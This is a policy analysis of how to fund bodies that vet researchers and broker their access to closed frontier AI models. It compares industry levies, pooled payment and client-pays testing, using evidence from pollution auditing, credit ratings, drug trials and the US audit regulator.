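# Industry levies and user fees as funding for AI model access intermediaries

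## What does a model access intermediary do, and who pays for it now?

A model access intermediary is a body that vets outside researchers and arranges their access to AI models that the developers keep closed. These companies, usually called frontier developers, are a small group, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. They sell the use of their models through chat products and programming interfaces but keep the models themselves on machines they control. University groups, non-profit organisations and specialist testing firms study these models from outside, for instance to find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon or whether a developer's claims about safety are true. They need the developer's permission for much of that work.

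An intermediary would make some of the access decisions and handle most of the paperwork, and it would need funding. One option is a levy, a payment the law requires from developers as a class. Firms in auditing, drug approval, securities broking, banking and gambling already pay for their own oversight or for research about them, so the idea can be judged by how those payments have worked.

### What the public interface leaves out

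Some developers release their models' weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, for anyone to download. A researcher who has the weights can run the model on her own hardware, keep a copy that never changes, retrain it and look at any intermediate step of its calculations. With a closed model, she can send text and read the reply through the developer's interface, but the developer may replace the model, cap the number of queries or suspend her account.

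*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) was an early study of how much model access matters to research. Bucknall and Trager sorted access into five kinds (sampling from the model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and background information such as training data), recorded which kinds 66 AI safety papers had used, and interviewed 12 researchers. The researchers had internal access to the models they studied in 26 of the 37 papers from private firms, compared with one of the 18 from academics. None of the 25 papers that tried to explain a model's inner workings relied on a programming interface alone.

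The search started from the publications of five AI organisations, which skews these counts towards company work. The counts also leave out projects that were never started, since they cover only published papers. The interviews are better evidence on those projects. Seven of the 12 researchers, all academics, said access could decide whether a project went ahead.

The most modest request researchers make is for control over sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Chat products hide these probabilities. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous reply once in 1,000 attempts. A researcher who can only send prompts and read replies needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing that reply, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 0.05. If she can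 see the probabilities, she can multiply them along the reply and work out how likely it is from a single pass. This can also save money, since a doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager how expensive it becomes to get statistically significant results through a paid interface. But the probabilities can also reveal trade secrets. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an outsider can use them to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

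Fine-tuning is further training on examples the researcher chooses. Researchers can use it to test whether a model's good behaviour survives retraining and to draw out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. To study a model's internals, they need access to its activations, which are the values it computes between the prompt and the answer. They often also need to change those values and observe the effect.

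Charnock and colleagues also count "helpful-only" models, which do not refuse requests, among the things evaluators may need. A public product usually refuses dangerous requests, and filters catch some of what gets past the refusal. A tester who meets a refusal learns that the safeguard worked that time, but very little about what the model could do without it.

Missing information can also lead researchers to wrong conclusions. Bucknall and Trager describe an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never gone through it. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, notes that researchers also benefit from studying older models after newer ones come out, but that developers often withdraw them.

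Three years on, outside evaluators get more access than they did, though unevenly. According to Charnock and colleagues, some recent evaluations have included access to the model's written reasoning and longer testing periods, but evaluators still mostly prompt the model and read its answers, with days rather than weeks to do it. Apollo Research, a specialist testing organisation, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

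*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026), a paper for the London defence institute RUSI, found that no shared international standard existed and that access decisions remained ad hoc. Definitions of access levels also differ. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, black-box, grey-box and white-box, and include the ability to fine-tune in white-box access. Hurel and colleagues borrow these levels but place fine-tuning on custom data under grey-box access.

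Researchers disagree about how deep access has to go, and the answer largely determines what an intermediary would cost. Bucknall and Trager found in 2023 that prompting a model and reading its outputs was enough for many evaluations at the time, though their interviewees doubted that this would last. If it is still enough, an intermediary mostly hands out credits and checks identities. If Charnock and colleagues are right that sampling alone cannot give high-confidence results, the intermediary has to run something closer to a secure laboratory.

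### The tasks, and what each one costs

*External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), which the Mozilla Foundation supported, proposes an independent access programme that would select and vet researchers, allocate subsidised use of the models, and authorise deeper access through a special interface or a sealed test environment. These tasks, together with the security controls that Hurel and colleagues recommend, form a fairly complete list of an intermediary's tasks.

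| Task | What it involves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Identity, affiliation, research plan and security practice of each applicant; personnel screening for deeper access | Specialist reviewers, screening checks |
| Secure facilities | Sealed computing environments, session logs, credentials that expire | Security engineers, hardware, monitoring |
| Contracts | Confidentiality, intellectual property, data destruction, disclosure of dangerous findings, protection for good-faith research | Lawyers |
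| Allocating scarce access | Calls for proposals, scientific review, division of credits and of testing time before a release | Reviewers, computing |
| Disputes | Refused applications, suspended accounts, quarrels over publication | An independent panel, case staff |

Secure facilities are probably the hardest item to price. Harrington and Vermeulen describe a remote design from the non-profit OpenMined. The researcher receives a mock model and mock data, writes her test against them and submits the code. The developer runs that code on the real model, and she downloads the results. She never has access to the weights, but each test uses the developer's machines. Another design uses secure enclaves, sealed areas of hardware that keep their contents hidden from the parties using them. Charnock and colleagues warn that these still require everyone to be online at the same time, and that such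 tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale.

The contracts protect researchers from claims for breach of contract or copyright, and companies from losing trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains these risks.

Design choices matter most in allocating access. Harrington and Vermeulen discuss a proposal for a review board that would recommend research projects and leave the final decision to the developer. They contrast it with Article 40(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, under which a large online platform can refuse a vetted researcher's data request only if it does not have the data or if sharing it would create significant security or confidentiality problems. The review board would need good reviewers, while the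 Article 40(4) arrangement needs a regulator to back the programme and someone to rule on contested refusals.

An intermediary would not take on all of these costs. Across seven categories of risk, Hurel and colleagues assign every recommended technical control to the developer, and 13 of the 14 sets of procedural and contractual controls to the developer and evaluator jointly. An intermediary could plausibly do this joint work (screening, agreements, offboarding) once for everybody, so that each pair of parties would not have to negotiate it separately. The developer's engineers would still have to build and guard the interface, and a levy that covered only the intermediary's budget would leave that expense where it is now.

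The security case deserves weight, but also some caution. Hurel and colleagues rate the power to alter a model's internals as the riskiest form of access, and this includes fine-tuning, which researchers badly want. They base their ratings on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and describe the ratings as indicative. Google supported the project, and frontier developers took part in the workshops alongside evaluators, so companies that would have to open their models helped assess how dangerous that would be. The ratings may still be right, but this is a reason to want incident data before anyone uses them to set a budget.

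There is little public information on actual prices. The nearest comparisons are research funds, whose totals don't measure an intermediary's running costs but do show that a shortage of staff can limit a well-funded scheme. *FAR.AI Grant Program* describes a scheme run by FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, with $12 million from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. The scheme accepts only researchers nominated by experts, because FAR.AI lacks the capacity to evaluate open applications. An intermediary with a generous computing budget and a small staff would face the same problem and would probably also rely on nominations, which favour people the insiders already know.

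### Who pays today

Developers provide much of outsiders' access in kind, as credits, model use or staff help instead of money. Harrington and Vermeulen mapped these programmes as they stood in August 2024. Anthropic offered safety researchers $1,000 in credits for its standard models. The offer did not include fine-tuning, and the usage policy still applied to researchers who provoked harmful output on purpose. OpenAI also gave credits, but it took four to six weeks to process applications and did not reply to unsuccessful applicants. Cohere, a smaller developer, offered grants and model access. Google had no such programme.

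More of these programmes have appeared since. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which vets security researchers and gives them access to more permissive models. Hurel and colleagues note that it covers only cybersecurity.

Developers also pay outsiders directly. OpenAI compensates the members of its Red Teaming Network, who attack its models to find weaknesses, and Anthropic has commissioned specialists on child safety, election integrity and weapons risks. This is probably the quickest way to get expert testing before a release, but it lets the developer choose both what is tested and who tests it.

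Government bodies test models and distribute resources for research. According to Hurel and colleagues, AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. It also leads a coalition that funds research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the coalition's total funding at £27 million. In the United States, the pilot of the National AI Research Resource gives computing and model access to researchers who apply through the National Science Foundation. Companies donated some of these resources. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits, and OpenAI gave up to $1.25 million in credits for model access. Although a public body ran the applications, Anthropic limited its donation, which was access for ten researchers, to work on climate change and excluded evaluations of its model Claude.

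The closest thing to a shared fund is the AI Safety Fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, set it up in October 2023 with philanthropic partners including Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Pledges came to more than $10 million, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund at first. The initial grants went to researchers the fund had approached, and only for work on deployed versions of models, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (April 2024). That rule excluded testing before release, when a finding could still delay a launch.

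In December 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of a second round of grants, chosen from over 100 proposals submitted to an open call. They had received more than $5 million in total, an average of more than $450,000 each. The Forum did not state the size of the first round in either announcement. If the fund's total is close to $10 million, less than half of it was left for the first round and all future grants. The Forum has reserved the future grants for narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems.

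By then the Forum had also taken over direct management of the fund from Meridian, an outside administrator that announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The association of the companies under study now runs the fund that pays for independent study of their models. The grants may be sound, and the recipients include university groups in California, Illinois and Toronto, but nothing obliged the companies to find another outside administrator.

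Few bodies yet do everything a model access intermediary would do. AISI tests models itself and funds research. The American pilot allocates resources on terms that its donors partly wrote, and the AI Safety Fund awards grants. Independent evaluators negotiate access one developer at a time. A researcher who wants to experiment on the internals of a closed model can usually apply only to the company that made it.

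### Ways of paying, and the meaning of capture

Six terms cover most of the alternatives.

- A levy is a compulsory payment that the law sets on a class of firms to fund a named body or purpose, and each firm owes it whether or not it uses any service. Every restaurant in a town might owe a yearly sum for food inspection, even in a year when no inspector calls.
- A user fee falls on whoever requests a service or holds a licence, like the charge for a passport.
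- A member assessment is a charge that a self-regulatory organisation sets on the firms or people who must belong to it. Lawyers' compulsory dues to a bar association work this way.
- Under client-pays, the party being checked chooses and pays its own checker. A house seller does so when she hires the surveyor whose report the buyers will read.
- A central pool takes in money from the firms, and a third party selects and pays the checkers from it. The landlords of a city could pay into one fund from which the housing office hires an inspector for each building.
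- An appropriation is money that a legislature votes to a body from general taxation, as with the budget of an army.

The testing that developers commission is almost purely client-pays. Under Meridian, the AI Safety Fund somewhat resembled a central pool, except that payments were voluntary and some came from philanthropists. The resemblance has weakened since the Forum took over, because the payers' own association now makes the selections. No levy supports any of the schemes described above, although New York has legislated for an assessment on developers and an AI Assessment Fund has been proposed.

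The standard worry about any industry funding is capture, where a body consistently favours the interests of the firms it has to oversee or study, at the public's expense. Industry funding alone doesn't prove capture, and neither does a single decision in a company's favour, since the company may have been right. Proof requires evidence of a pattern of such decisions and of resulting harm to the public.

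A body that expects a payer to cut its budget after an unwelcome report may soften the report or never commission it. In a small field, the same organizations can also be linked in several ways. Apollo Research, which tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, has received money from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic helped to endow. FAR.AI, which makes grants itself, has also received money from the fund.

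Developers can influence an intermediary without paying it if its reviewers used to work for them or hope to. Personal acquaintance can have a similar effect. Harrington and Vermeulen cite an earlier study that found a "strong impression" among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved one's chances with its programmes.

Developers can also influence evaluators by controlling information and access. Charnock and colleagues complain that evaluators often receive facts about a model that they cannot verify, and a body that depends on a company's account of its own training data will tend to ask questions that can be answered from that account. Harrington and Vermeulen report that by 2024 AISI had failed to get some models before release, despite the companies' voluntary commitments. Developers could not threaten AISI's budget, because it is a government institute, but they could still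 withhold their models.

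## Does it matter who pays the checker?

One argument for a levy is that testers soften their reports when the developer chooses and pays them, and would have less reason to if they were paid from a pool and chosen by someone else. Economists have examined this argument in pollution auditing and bond rating, and medical researchers a related one in drug trials.

### How repeat business affects a report

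An auditor who reports that a factory is polluting may lose it as a client, because the owner can hire someone else next year. The auditor knows this before she writes her report. Whether she understates the pollution depends on how losing the client compares with the penalty for lying.

Suppose a checker makes a profit of $10,000 a year from inspecting a factory and would keep the work for five more years if the owner liked her report. An unfavourable report halves her chance of keeping it, so reporting honestly costs her an expected $25,000. If the regulator detects one false report in 50 and then withdraws a licence worth $500,000 to her, lying costs her an expected $10,000. Lying therefore leaves her an expected $15,000 better off, even though detection would ruin her.

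In general, a false report pays when

(fall in the chance of keeping the client) × (value of the client's future business) > (chance of detection) × (cost of detection).

A central pool with assigned auditors reduces the left-hand side to zero. The owner can no longer dismiss the auditor, and the pool pays her the same fee whatever she writes. She now loses nothing by being honest, so even a one-in-50 risk of losing her licence is reason enough to tell the truth.

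An owner can influence an auditor by picking her or by negotiating her fee. If he picks her, she has to please him to get the work, even when the money goes through a pool. If someone else picks her but he still negotiates the fee, he can offer a higher one for a favorable report.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes two further problems with letting the owner choose and pay the auditor. A reputation for leniency attracts other clients, so an auditor has more to gain from being lenient than one factory's fees. And if she and the owner have agreed in advance what the report will say, taking measurements is a waste of money, and auditors who skip them can charge the least.

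A pool does not prevent an owner from bribing an assigned auditor, or an auditor with a guaranteed fee from doing no work. Duflo and colleagues therefore argue that assignment, adequate fixed pay and independent checks on the auditors depend on one another. They also cite Max Bazerman and his co-authors, who suggest that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If that is right, a new payment rule might change very little.

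### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly environmental audits from its more polluting plants since 1996, when the state's High Court set up the scheme. Each plant hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures water and air pollution, and reports to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The court's safeguards require auditors to be recertified every two years, bar audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and let the Board strike off an auditor who files false reports. Yet plants, auditors and the Board all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants that disclosed what they paid for an audit gave an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), while proper measurement at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about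 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

With the Board's cooperation, the researchers took all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this kind of audit, and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to use that auditor.
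- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of an audit with a small margin.
- Staff from engineering colleges went back unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These were the back-checks.
- From the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

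Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors had no warning. This let the researchers compare auditors' reports with independent staff's measurements under both systems.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over back-checks, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | about 5 percentage points |
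| Audit readings of airborne particles just under the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it) | 73 per cent | 39 per cent |
| Back-check readings of airborne particles in the same band | 19 per cent | 14 per cent |

Under the old system, auditors reported many false readings. They reported only 7 per cent of plants as over the limit for airborne particles, while back-checks showed that 59 per cent were over it. The false readings were most often a little below the limit, presumably because a spotless record would have attracted more attention.

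Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent but didn't disappear. The particle readings still bunched under the limit more than the back-check readings did.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, which makes it possible to test whether the new system changed auditors' reporting or just attracted more honest auditors. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. A second within-firm comparison used the gap between audits and back-checks, which allows for real differences in pollution. Its result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. Together, the results suggest that auditors can change their reporting while they remain in the business.

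Plants under the new system also polluted less. In a survey about six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a modest difference relative to how widely readings varied. This result is weaker than the one on reporting. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group also accounted for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they think those readings were genuine because the plants had long records of violations. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be chance.

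The cuts came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the Board was likely to act on accurate reports of their pollution. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70 per cent of cases when readings were more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent when they were less than one and a half times the limit.

### A package of four reforms

The payment rule was only one of the four changes, and its share of the effect is unknown. Duflo and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of assignment, central payment, back-checks and bonuses, because they introduced all four together and had too few plants to test each alone.

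Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. This evidence is weaker than a randomised comparison, though, because every auditor in the new system became eligible for the bonus at the same time. Auditors had also reported higher pollution during the first year, before the bonus began, so the other three reforms together had some effect. Audit firms also reported more accurately at plants under the old system when a college had recently back-checked one of their clients, which tentatively suggests that the fear of a second measurement had its own effect.

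Higher fees alone are unlikely to explain the difference in reporting. An audit firm working under both systems had the extra income whichever kind of plant it audited, yet it still reported differently at the two kinds. The authors expect that, without monitoring, auditors would have kept any increase or returned part of it to their clients.

A levy on its own would supply only the pooled money in the Gujarat design. The experiment did not measure what pooled money achieves alone, and the researchers doubt that it would achieve much, since a plant that can still choose its auditor can still shop for a lenient one. A law that taxed AI developers but let each pick its testers would leave out the part of the design that made the auditors hard to dismiss.

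The pool also differed from a levy because the researchers raised the money and the plants did not pay into it. The research team, which had no long-term relationship with the plants, assigned the auditors. The study therefore did not test whether a pool that the plants paid into, run by a permanent manager they could lobby, would have worked as well. Duflo and colleagues warn that results could fade after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

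They roughly estimate a cost of $1,300 per plant, against benefits of $7,300 from lower pollution, but call these numbers far from definitive. Still, the cost estimate includes the extra monitoring, and a budget for an AI testing pool would need a similar item.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies grade how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. The two big American agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), used to charge the investors who read the ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and S&P did the same in July 1974. For the four years in between, Moody's earned its fees from the companies it graded while S&P still charged investors.

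Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used that gap in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, which compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. If bonds in general had become safer, both agencies should have raised their ratings, so a rise at S&P relative to Moody's needs another explanation.

Before the switch, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did, but afterwards the difference vanished. In a summary of the work, Jiang and colleagues estimate that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Investors accept less interest on a better-rated bond, and the rise lowered the rate by about a tenth of a percentage point. That saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 money.

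S&P gave higher grades only to bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had more to gain or the issuer had more need of a good grade. This is better evidence of a conflict of interest than the average rise in grades, because a general relaxation of S&P's methods would have raised the grades of other bonds too.

The study covers only one change at one agency, half a century ago. Moody's was charging issuers throughout, so the comparison shows that S&P's ratings moved to the level of an issuer-paid rival's, but not which level was correct.

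*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same events in the opposite way. It found that the more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher future profits at the rated companies. Agencies that charged issuers also became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies that charged investors. The paper suggests that a company shares more private information with an agency it has a contract with, so S&P would have raised its grades because it knew more.

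The pattern that Jiang and colleagues found could reflect either pressure on the agency or better information, because riskier companies have more reason to press for a good grade and private information probably matters more at those companies too. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) comes closer to testing the effect of repeat business. Mählmann found that companies with longer relationships with an agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies but did not default less often. Investors also demanded a discount on the bonds of companies with long relationships. For long relationships at least, these results look more like pressure and gaming than better information.

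Fazeli (2020) argues in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* that charging investors creates its own bias. He found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so a generous rating lets them own a higher-yielding bond while holding less capital. This was a draft paper about one agency, but the mechanism is plausible, and it applies to any pool of funding because whoever fills or controls the pool also has preferences about the findings.

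In section 939F of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress required the SEC, the American securities regulator, to study ratings for structured finance products (securities built from bundles of loans or other assets) and then to set up a central system for assigning raters if it found one necessary or appropriate. SEC staff published the study as the *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012), on which the commissioners expressed no view. By January 2012, Congress's audit office, GAO, had identified seven other ways to pay rating agencies, including random selection. Nobody had put any of them into practice, and some of the people who proposed them saw little point in developing them further because regulators and legislators seemed unlikely to adopt them.

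Duflo and colleagues wrote a year later that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor directly. Evidence on pools is thin largely because few people have tried them.

### Sponsors and research findings

An access intermediary would serve researchers as well as auditors. Unlike auditors, researchers don't certify that a model has passed, but they may want another grant or period of access from the same company. A company that pays for a study can also influence more than the study's conclusion.

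Medicine has the most evidence on this. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) pooled research on drug and device studies in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review published by Cochrane. They found 75 papers that compared studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

Their main measure is the risk ratio, which is the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with that feature. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal.

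| Outcome | Risk ratio (95 per cent confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence, as graded in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 out of 100 independently funded studies found that a product worked, about 76 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to support any conclusion. Conclusions also matched the results less often in industry-sponsored studies (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers), so some of the bias seems to arise when authors write up their results.

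Ordinary quality checks do not catch the problem. Industry-sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard tests of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) reports that sponsors can also affect a study through its question, its design, selective reporting and "spin". For example, a well-run trial can still compare a new drug with a weak alternative.

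The senior author, Lisa Bero, called the evidence of bias "definitive" in the same article. The review's own grades are more cautious, and I would rely on those. Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, and companies may fund products that already look promising, which would produce more favourable results even if the researchers were honest. That selection is a weaker explanation for why conclusions disagree with results.

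The comparison also groups studies that companies ran themselves with studies they partly or fully funded. A levy-funded grant, where the company chooses neither the researcher nor the question, is further from sponsorship than either. But companies can influence research questions through the conditions they attach to model access, as well as through funding. Anthropic's donation of model access to the American research pilot excluded evaluations of Claude, which ruled out a whole subject before any researcher had applied. Such influence would remain if a pool paid for the research but developers could still set these conditions.

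### What carries over to AI access

Testers' dependence on repeat business is probably a bigger problem in AI than it was for auditors in Gujarat. A pollution auditor who lost one plant could approach hundreds of others, but a specialist firm that loses one frontier developer has lost a large part of its market, so the value of future business in the calculation above is high. Reputation may offset some of this. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reasons to protect their reputation for accuracy, but add that recent American experience suggests this isn't enough without oversight.

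The rest of the Gujarat package is harder to copy. A back-check works because two people with the same equipment can measure the same chimney and expect similar numbers. Two teams looking for a dangerous ability in a model may reach different findings because one was more skilled or had more time, so a difference would not prove that either had slanted its report. An AI pool could still pay for repeat tests on a sample of models, using agreed methods and equal access, but it would have to judge auditors on more than one number.

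Drawing testers by lot for every release would also waste what earlier testers had learned about a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's books. The 2014 bond study gives another reason for longer assignments, which is that a company may tell more to a checker it knows. They would bring back some of the familiarity that worried Bazerman, but not the threat of dismissal, as long as the developer cannot end or extend them.

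These findings support paying assigned checkers from a pool over having clients pay their own checkers. They are much weaker evidence about where the pool's money should come from, because the Gujarat experiment, the bond studies and the Cochrane review did not compare a levy with an appropriation. The source may make no difference to an assigned auditor on a fixed fee, because her pay doesn't depend on her report in either case, but it matters to whoever runs the pool. Like fee-funded bank supervisors, a manager funded by a levy may worry that the firms will lobby to reduce it. A manager who relies on an appropriation has to worry about the legislature's next budget.

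## Has a levy kept the US audit regulator independent?

American companies that sell shares to the public must publish audited accounts, and each company hires and pays its own auditor. Congress kept this arrangement when it reformed auditing in 2002, but changed who pays for oversight of the auditors. The accounting profession had paid until then, but since 2002 most of the money has come from a levy on the audited companies.

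### A board the profession could stop paying

The Public Oversight Board began work in 1977 as the outside monitor of the accounting profession's self-regulation. That system relied mainly on peer review, in which one accounting firm hired another to examine its procedures. About 1,200 firms took part through the SEC Practice Section, which, despite its name, belonged to the profession's association, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. According to the board's last *Annual Report* (2002), the firms' dues paid for the board, up to $5.2 million a year. The dues were a form of member assessment, but the section held the money and approved the board's invoices.

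In December 1999, the SEC asked the board for a special review of whether the section's members were obeying the rules on independence, according to a later letter from the SEC's chief accountant (SEC, 2000). These rules forbid auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, for example. The SEC had already found breaches at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the five largest firms. The board drew up a plan for reviewing the eight largest firms.

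In May 2000 the section told the board that it would not approve any invoice that included charges for the special reviews until all parties had agreed on a work plan (Brumbeloe, 2000). The Journal of Accountancy reported that the SEC also had to agree to the scope before funding would resume.

Although a payer can reasonably ask to see a work plan, the firms under review belonged to the section, so its condition gave them a say in when an inquiry into their own conduct would start and how far it would go. Not all the firms wanted this, and PwC's chief executive, James Schiro, called for the funding to continue and offered to pay his firm's share, according to Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence*.

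The SEC and the firms later agreed on reviews of the five largest firms, but in January 2002 the board's chairman, Charles Bowsher (2002), was still looking for another body to take over the reviews. It is hard to judge how much of the delay came from the refusal to pay, because the two sides also disagreed about the plan.

By then the energy company Enron had collapsed and the SEC had proposed a new structure for overseeing auditors. The board voted to close. Bowsher told the SEC that the board could no longer oversee the profession effectively and that "it would mislead the public to seem to do so". In a last white paper, described in Journal of Accountancy's *Professional Issues* (2002), the board asked Congress to create a successor by law and to let it fund accounting standards through fees on public companies. In the Federal Register (2002) that July, the SEC listed the board's "ineffectiveness"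 among its reasons for reform.

### How the accounting support fee works

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies and broker-dealers, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms. Its 2026 budget is about 70 times the old board's budget ceiling, largely because it employs its own inspectors, while the old board mostly watched firms review one another.

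Section 109 of the act funds this through a levy called the accounting support fee. Because the levy couldn't raise money until the rules for collecting it were written, Congress also let the Treasury advance the first year's costs from the SEC's unspent appropriations.

The PCAOB writes its own budget, but the SEC is involved almost from the start. For the 2026 budget, the PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its programmes in March 2025 and received general guidance. It then submitted a preliminary budget, which the two staffs reviewed together. On 26 November the SEC sent its formal response, a "passback" letter. The PCAOB adopted the budget on 19 December, and the SEC approved it on 22 January 2026 in its *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026). The PCAOB can't spend outside the approved budget without going back to the SEC.

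The PCAOB calculates the fee by taking its budget and subtracting the registration and annual fees that audit firms paid in the previous year. The fee can't exceed the expenses it is meant to cover. The PCAOB then divides the fee among three kinds of payer.

| Payer | Size at which payment starts | What determines the share | Total for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed companies | Average market value above $75 million | Average monthly market value | $280.3 million, together with funds |
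| Investment funds | Average value above $500 million | One-tenth of market value or net assets | Included above |
| Broker-dealers | Average tentative net capital above $5 million | Average quarterly tentative net capital | $25.7 million |

Tentative net capital is roughly a broker-dealer's financial cushion before deductions for the riskiness of the securities it holds. For companies, PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives this formula:

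company's bill = total due from companies and funds × (company's average market value ÷ sum of all payers' average market values, with funds counted at one-tenth).

Suppose a company was worth $50 billion on average during 2025 and the sum for all payers was $50 trillion, a round number used for illustration. The company accounts for 0.1 per cent of that sum, so it owes $280,300. An investment fund of the same size would count as $5 billion and owe $28,030. If all share prices doubled, neither bill would change, because the budget fixes the total levy and market values only determine each payer's share. The company also gets a second bill, calculated the same way, for the body that sets accounting standards.

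A company that thinks the PCAOB has put it in the wrong class or miscalculated its fee has 60 days to petition for a correction. It cannot use the petition to object to the size of the budget or to an inspection. An unpaid bill collects interest at 6 per cent a year after 30 days. With a few exceptions, an auditor may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue, so audit firms help to collect the money that pays for their own inspections.

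Congress also directed the fines that the PCAOB imposes to scholarships for accounting students, so the PCAOB can't balance its budget by fining more firms. It may take money from other sources, such as publication sales, if the SEC judges that this does not endanger the PCAOB's independence.

### The payers and the firms under inspection

The PCAOB gets the largest share of its money from the audited companies, according to its *Accounting Support Fee*. The audit firms it inspects pay only registration and annual fees, so KPMG or PwC can't respond to a harsh inspection by withholding the PCAOB's income, as the profession did with the old board in 2000.

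Listed companies also have reasons to prefer less demanding audits, since tougher ones cost them more and some managers would rather not have anyone look closely at their accounts. But the levy is spread so widely that few companies have much reason to fight it. In the early years the PCAOB sent levy notices to more than 8,500 companies and funds. Just under two-thirds of them owed $1,000 or less, according to Euromoney's *Large US corporates take Sarbanes-Oxley hit*, while the biggest 1,000 owed 87 per cent of the total. Even a company with 1 per cent of the total market value would owe only about $2.8 million for 2026.

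A levy on frontier AI developers would be compulsory, like the PCAOB's, but would lack both of these protections. The developers would pay for the study of their own models, and in that respect would be more like the accounting firms of 2000 than today's listed companies. There would also be very few of them. If five developers split the $280.3 million equally, each would owe about $56 million, enough to justify a serious lobbying effort. A levy on the many businesses that use the models would be closer to the PCAOB's funding.

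### Whether inspections work, and how one firm got around them

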